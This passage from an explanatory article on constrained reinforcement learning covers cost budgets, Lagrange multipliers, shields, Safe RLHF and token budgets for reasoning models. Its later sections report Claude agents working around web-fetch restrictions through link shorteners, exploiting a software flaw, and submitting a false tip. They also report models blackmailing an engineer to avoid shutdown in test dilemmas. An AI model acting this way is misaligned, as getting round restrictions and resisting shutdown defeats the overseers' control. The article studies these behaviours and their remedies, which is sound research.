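| Two-legged runner | 12.3% | 15.8% | 23.9% |
| Four-legged runner | 35.6% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

A budget input therefore gives rather loose control. However, an episode can go over budget without breaking a limit on average cost, as the delivery robot's best policy shows. The size of the excess matters too. On the four-legged runner, the version with the multiplier went over budget about half as often, but by about 12 on average instead of 6 when it did, so the average excess over all episodes stayed about the same. The multiplier itself explains little of the drop in frequency, because the same version went over budget in only 21.0% of episodes with the multiplier held at zero.

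The test tasks were new, but their budgets came from the same range as those in training. The results don't show what the network would do with a much smaller budget than it had ever received.

### Changing the price of a frozen policy

The test-time multiplier in that experiment, λ, does let a frozen policy respond to a changed penalty. A second output of the network predicts each action's immediate cost, ĉ. The program multiplies the action's probability by e^(−λĉ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the robot gives F and A a probability of 50% each and predicts costs of 1 and 0, setting λ to 2 reduces F's probability to 12%. λ starts at zero, rises after an episode over budget and falls after one under budget.

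Kwon and colleagues prove that, with the history held fixed, raising λ never raises the average predicted cost. The rate of decrease equals the variance of the predicted costs, so changing λ has no effect if every action has the same predicted cost. The theorem doesn't cover actual costs over a whole episode, because the network predicts only the next step and an action with a low predicted cost can lead to high costs later. On the four-legged runner, the multiplier raised the average cost compared with leaving λ at zero, although it reduced the number of episodes over budget.

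This multiplier works more like an adjustable mask than a penalty applied during training. The robot's own logit for F does not change, and resetting λ to zero restores the probability of F to 50%.

*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) also adjusts its multiplier, λ, at test time, which reduced violations. It keeps λ fixed during training, partly to encourage exploration. The method combines a learned policy with trajectory optimization, so the improvement doesn't show that the policy itself learned to respond to the price.

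### A frozen policy in new conditions

A frozen policy can also violate its limit because the situation has changed. Suppose the robot observes F's current reward. During training, λ is 5 and F's reward varies between 5 and 10, so F is never worth more than 5 after the penalty and A is always the better route. The robot could learn never to take F, or it could learn to take F whenever its reward minus 5 exceeds 6. Both rules produce the same behavior throughout training, so the penalty doesn't determine which one the network learns. If F's reward then rises to 12, a robot that learned the first rule still takes A, while one that learned the second takes F and crosses the zone.

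New conditions can also cause violations without increasing the reward for them. If construction work sends route A into the zone on 40% of trips, a robot that still takes F a quarter of the time, as it learned to do, will average 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55 crossings per trip and exceed its budget.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a policy that became unsafe after a small change, an increase in run length. The policy learned to move a cart to the right while keeping a pole on top of it within 0.15 radians of upright. It was trained on 200-step runs and was always safe in tests of that length. In 1,000-step runs, its safety fell to essentially zero, although the cart still traveled well. With a shield, safety stayed at 100%.

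Bastani defines safety as the share of visited states that are within the limit. But if the first 200 steps were as safe as before, that share couldn't fall below 20% in a run of 1,000 steps, so the near-zero figure is probably the share of runs that stayed safe throughout.

The paper doesn't mention a penalty for tipping the pole too far, so the result doesn't show that restraint learned from a penalty disappears in longer runs. The short training horizon is a more likely cause. A policy trained with a 200-step horizon has no incentive to avoid a slow drift that takes 250 steps to cross the limit.

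Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies that did train under cost constraints. They used eight algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each policy trained on one patient in one-day runs. They then froze the policies and tested them on other patients in seven-day runs, measuring the share of time that blood glucose stayed within a healthy range. The target was more than 80%.

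PPO-Lagrangian kept the training patient in range 85.3% of the time, but unseen patients only 75.2%. Achiam and colleagues' method fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, did badly on both the training patient and unseen patients, at 37% and 39%.

The reward also favored healthy glucose levels, so these policies probably didn't give up safety for reward. The new patients absorbed and responded to insulin differently, and the policies couldn't observe those differences directly. A policy trained with a penalty can learn which doses suit one patient without learning how to find the right doses for another.

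Adding a shield during the test helped most policies. The shield predicted each patient's glucose from their recent history and lowered the probability of risky recommendations. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range from 78.8% to nearly 93%. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made results worse. It recommended too much insulin when glucose was high, then food when glucose fell too low, which started the cycle again.

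## Language models trained with blocked actions or priced violations

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), sampled from a softmax over a vocabulary of many thousands. When a model works as an agent, some of its tokens form tool calls, which are commands that another program runs, such as a request for a web page.

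Constrained decoding is an action mask for language models because it gives disallowed tokens a probability of zero before each token is sampled. A program that refuses a tool call is a shield applied after the model has chosen an action, and a fixed token limit cuts off any response that runs too long. A softer method uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalize harm or length.

But a language model starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones, so it may already give a forbidden action a high score, as with the delivery robot whose logit for F started at 3. Its input can also describe its limits, either in the prompt or in the error message that follows a refused command.

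### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, since a model that refuses every question is harmless but useless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores helpfulness and harm separately and treats harm as a constraint.

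Their crowdworkers ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, C.

The cost model needs the labels because rankings fix only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every answer's cost would leave the rankings unchanged but could put safe answers over the limit. If y₁ is the more harmful answer in a pair, the training loss is

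−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of y₁ above that of y₂. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, so zero marks the boundary.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. This is looser than the delivery robot's budget, because safe answers have negative costs and can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero. An adjustable safety margin lowers the permitted average but still allows offsetting.

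Training then alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier, as in the Lagrangian methods for robots. Dai and colleagues chose a learned multiplier over a fixed weight so the penalty would respond quickly to changes in harmfulness. They ran three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave both safe and harmful answers. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Human evaluators found the trained model more helpful and less harmful, and the method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting.

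*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends this design to models that take images as well as text. It keeps the alternating updates and the division by 1 + λ, and estimates the current cost from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. The average smooths out noise but delays the multiplier's response, which could make oscillations worse. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a learned one.

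*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three more successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, keeps the language model's weights frozen and trades reward against cost while the model generates text, so switching LARA off restores the model's original behavior.

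### The pull of the original model

RLHF usually also penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model, typically the version from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The robot's problem had no such term, and it changes what a multiplier does. For a fixed λ, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)) / β),

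where x is the prompt, y is the answer and π_ref is the reference model. The price on harm scales down the probability that the reference model gave to a harmful answer, but never reduces it to zero.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses only between F and A, with a reference policy and β = 1. F earns 4 points more than A before the penalty λ, so the odds of choosing F over A are the reference odds times e^(4 − λ). The penalty needed to meet the budget now depends on both the budget and the reference policy.

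| Budget (crossings per trip) | λ needed if the reference takes F on 50% of trips | λ needed if the reference takes F on 90% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 8.4 |

Without the reference policy, the right price was 4 in all four cases and did not determine the mixture of routes. Here each price has a single best policy, but this depends on a fairly strong pull toward the reference policy. At β = 0.01, all four prices lie between 4.01 and 4.05, and a small error in λ can again turn a policy that rarely crosses into one that nearly always does.

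The formula also shows why suppressing a strong habit from pretraining takes a larger penalty. If the operator later sets λ to zero and training continues, the robot moves toward taking F on at least 98% of trips with either reference policy. The pull toward the reference model preserves a constraint only if the reference model already satisfied it.

### Budgets for reasoning models

Length is an easier constraint to study than harm because a program can count tokens exactly. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and longer chains cost more to run. *LACONIC* (2026) penalizes length with a learned multiplier and sets a budget for the average number of tokens per response.

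The team trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model that tends to write long responses, for 300 steps at budgets of 1,000, 1,500, 1,750 and 2,000 tokens, keeping all other settings the same. Average length quickly fell below each budget and then stayed near it. Across a wide range of budgets, the method matched or exceeded the reward of earlier length-control methods while using fewer tokens.

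This result is better than the delivery robot example might suggest, since the robot switched between extremes. A likely reason is that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns. If the first 1,000 tokens help much more than the next 1,000, each penalty size has its own best length, whereas every crossing gains the robot the same 4 points. But as in Spoor and colleagues' experiments, each setting had its own training run, so the results don't show how a trained model would respond to a new limit.

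*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) makes performance the constraint instead of the objective. Its method, PALU, looks for the shortest reasoning that keeps performance above a threshold, so the multiplier sets the penalty for lost performance. While performance is good enough, the multiplier stays small and PALU keeps cutting the length budget. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be to minimize crossings while still earning 7 points per trip. The answer is again 0.25 crossings per trip, and the multiplier is 0.25 crossings per point.

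A Lagrange multiplier on average length lets a model use more tokens on hard problems if it uses fewer on easy ones. Three answers of 500 tokens and one of 2,500 meet an average limit of 1,000, but a fixed limit of 1,000 per answer would cut off the long one. *ThinkPrune*, a method covered in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), trains with strict limits and penalizes the responses it cuts off, so it combines a block with a penalty, like the informed shields in Snake.

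Even without a penalty, cutting off responses can teach a model to be brief, which masking a single action usually can't do. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems with 6,000 tokens of reasoning and 60% with 3,000, and the limit is 4,000. The longer approach now gets no reward because the response is cut off before the answer. Training therefore makes the early tokens that lead to the longer approach less likely, even though the limit doesn't block them. If the developer freezes the model and lifts the limit, every response that would have finished in time stays the same. If training continues without the limit, the longer approach again gets more reward than the shorter one, and responses should grow.

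The survey also describes AnytimeReasoner, which draws token budgets at random during training, cuts off the model's reasoning at those limits, and rewards the answers the model can give from its reasoning up to each cutoff. Because the cutoffs are unpredictable, this training favors useful progress early in the reasoning, which should make the model's performance less dependent on any one limit.

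### Limits written into the prompt

A language model can also receive the limit as text. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) adds an instruction to the prompt to use an exact number of reasoning tokens, and lowers that number as training proceeds. The reward for length peaks at the requested number and falls on either side, so the number is more a target than a ceiling. A model that needs only 200 tokens loses reward for stopping there when the prompt specifies 1,000.

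*BudgetThinker* (2025) uses special control tokens to make a model aware of its token budget, and it penalizes going over the budget more heavily than falling short. With a budget of 1,000, responses of 800 and 1,200 tokens both miss by 20%, but the longer one loses more reward. Training moves through a series of shrinking budgets, then ends with a phase that mixes them all. The designers added this last phase because they expected training on small budgets to make the model forget how to use larger ones, even though it can read its current budget.

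A simple way to test whether a model uses the number in its prompt is to change only that number. To test whether the model relies on enforcement, a developer could remove the cutoff but keep the number, since removing both would mix up the two effects.

### Masks on text

Constrained decoding differs from masking a robot's route because each answer contains many choices, and the mask may affect only one of them. Suppose a sales assistant must not quote prices, so the program blocks digits after "The price is". At first the model opens 90% of its answers with those words and 10% with "Please ask our sales team". Without the mask, it would follow "The price is" with a digit 99% of the time, but the mask leaves only "available on request".

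If people rate the two answers equally, training does not push the model toward either opening. It also can't change what follows "The price is", because the only allowed continuation already has a probability of 1 under the mask, so its gradient is zero. With the mask off, the model would quote a price in 89% of its answers (0.9 × 0.99).

If people prefer the answer about the sales team, training makes the other opening rarer. If it falls to 5% of answers, lifting the mask would produce prices in only about 5% of answers, because the model has learned to avoid the words that lead up to the blocked tokens. Training hasn't changed the scores of the digits themselves, though, so a user who typed "The price is" and asked the model to continue would still get a price almost every time. An experiment that removes constrained decoding after training should therefore include prompts that stop just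 before a blocked token, as well as ordinary ones.

### Refused tool calls and workarounds

When a language-model agent's tool call fails, the agent normally sees the failure and chooses what to do next, whereas the delivery robot's shield picks another route for it. The agent also has far more than three actions, so blocking one command may leave dozens of others that reach the same result, including some the designer never thought of.

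Training can easily favor these workarounds. Suppose completing a task earns 1 point, while stopping to report an obstacle earns nothing. A workaround that succeeds one time in ten earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than stopping earns, even if a monitor blocks the other nine attempts. If a report earned 0.2 points, stopping would score higher.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases of this kind. Anthropic found that its Claude models had used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool, and had reached data that required an access token or a fee. They had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company considers the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits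 a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classes most of the reported behaviors as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given.

"Most" here means most of the cases Anthropic reported, not most of the restrictions Claude met. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs with an incident. A run in which Claude met a restriction and stopped wouldn't count as an incident, so the reported cases can't show how often Claude stops.

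They also don't show which training method caused the behavior. Rewards for finishing tasks could have encouraged it, but so could pretraining, or safety training that didn't cover this kind of situation. Anthropic has extended its review to the reinforcement-learning environments in which Claude has internet access. Finding workarounds that earned reward there would be much stronger evidence that rewards for finishing tasks encouraged the behavior.

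Anthropic is changing its training and, as Rijo reports, has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring is reliable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task, as Wagener and colleagues' interventions did, leaves the agent no chance to look for another way around the block. However, the classifier is a safeguard on tests, and the model learns nothing from it unless the blocked attempts are also used in training.

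### Training on reasons

Developers can also train a model on examples and explanations of good behavior, without blocking actions or learning a penalty for violations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They think earlier Claude models failed these tests mainly because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. In unfamiliar situations, the models seemed to fall back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

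The first attempt fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, using only transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. Every example also lowers the scores of the alternatives, as in the naive masking that Huang and Ontañón described. The training helped surprisingly little.

| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
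| None | – | 22% |
| Good actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The team got the fuller reasoning by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, while it wrote the examples. They removed those instructions before training. The reasoning is the explanation in the visible answer, since the model's separate thinking mode was off.

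Training on the advice data changed what Claude did when it was the agent with the tools, even though in those conversations a human has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. It also gave the best overall score on a broader automated test of alignment. Training on dilemmas similar to the test dilemmas had lowered the rate of misbehavior on them, but had not improved results on separate audits as much. Training on similar dilemmas is therefore a risky fix, because much of the problem remains and the test dilemmas no longer reveal it.

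Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the artificial dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't train on them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only other released model that did, later sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. A single incident can't establish that narrow training was the cause, especially without rates for other models.

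It's less certain that the reasons made the difference. In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team left out this step, misaligned behavior rose from about 1% to 19%. But the rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanations. Testing the effect of the reasons alone would require a dataset with the same final advice and weaker reasons.

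In another set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat-based safety training sped up improvement on the dilemmas, even though the tools were never useful for the task. Both results suggest that where the restraint applies depends heavily on the range of situations in training.

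Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning. But that training used environments aimed at harmlessness, so it rewarded the same restraint that the documents had taught. This is like continuing to train the delivery robot with the penalty for F still in place. A harder test would reward the model for getting around restrictions and measure how long its restraint lasted. The team doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in environments that encourage it.
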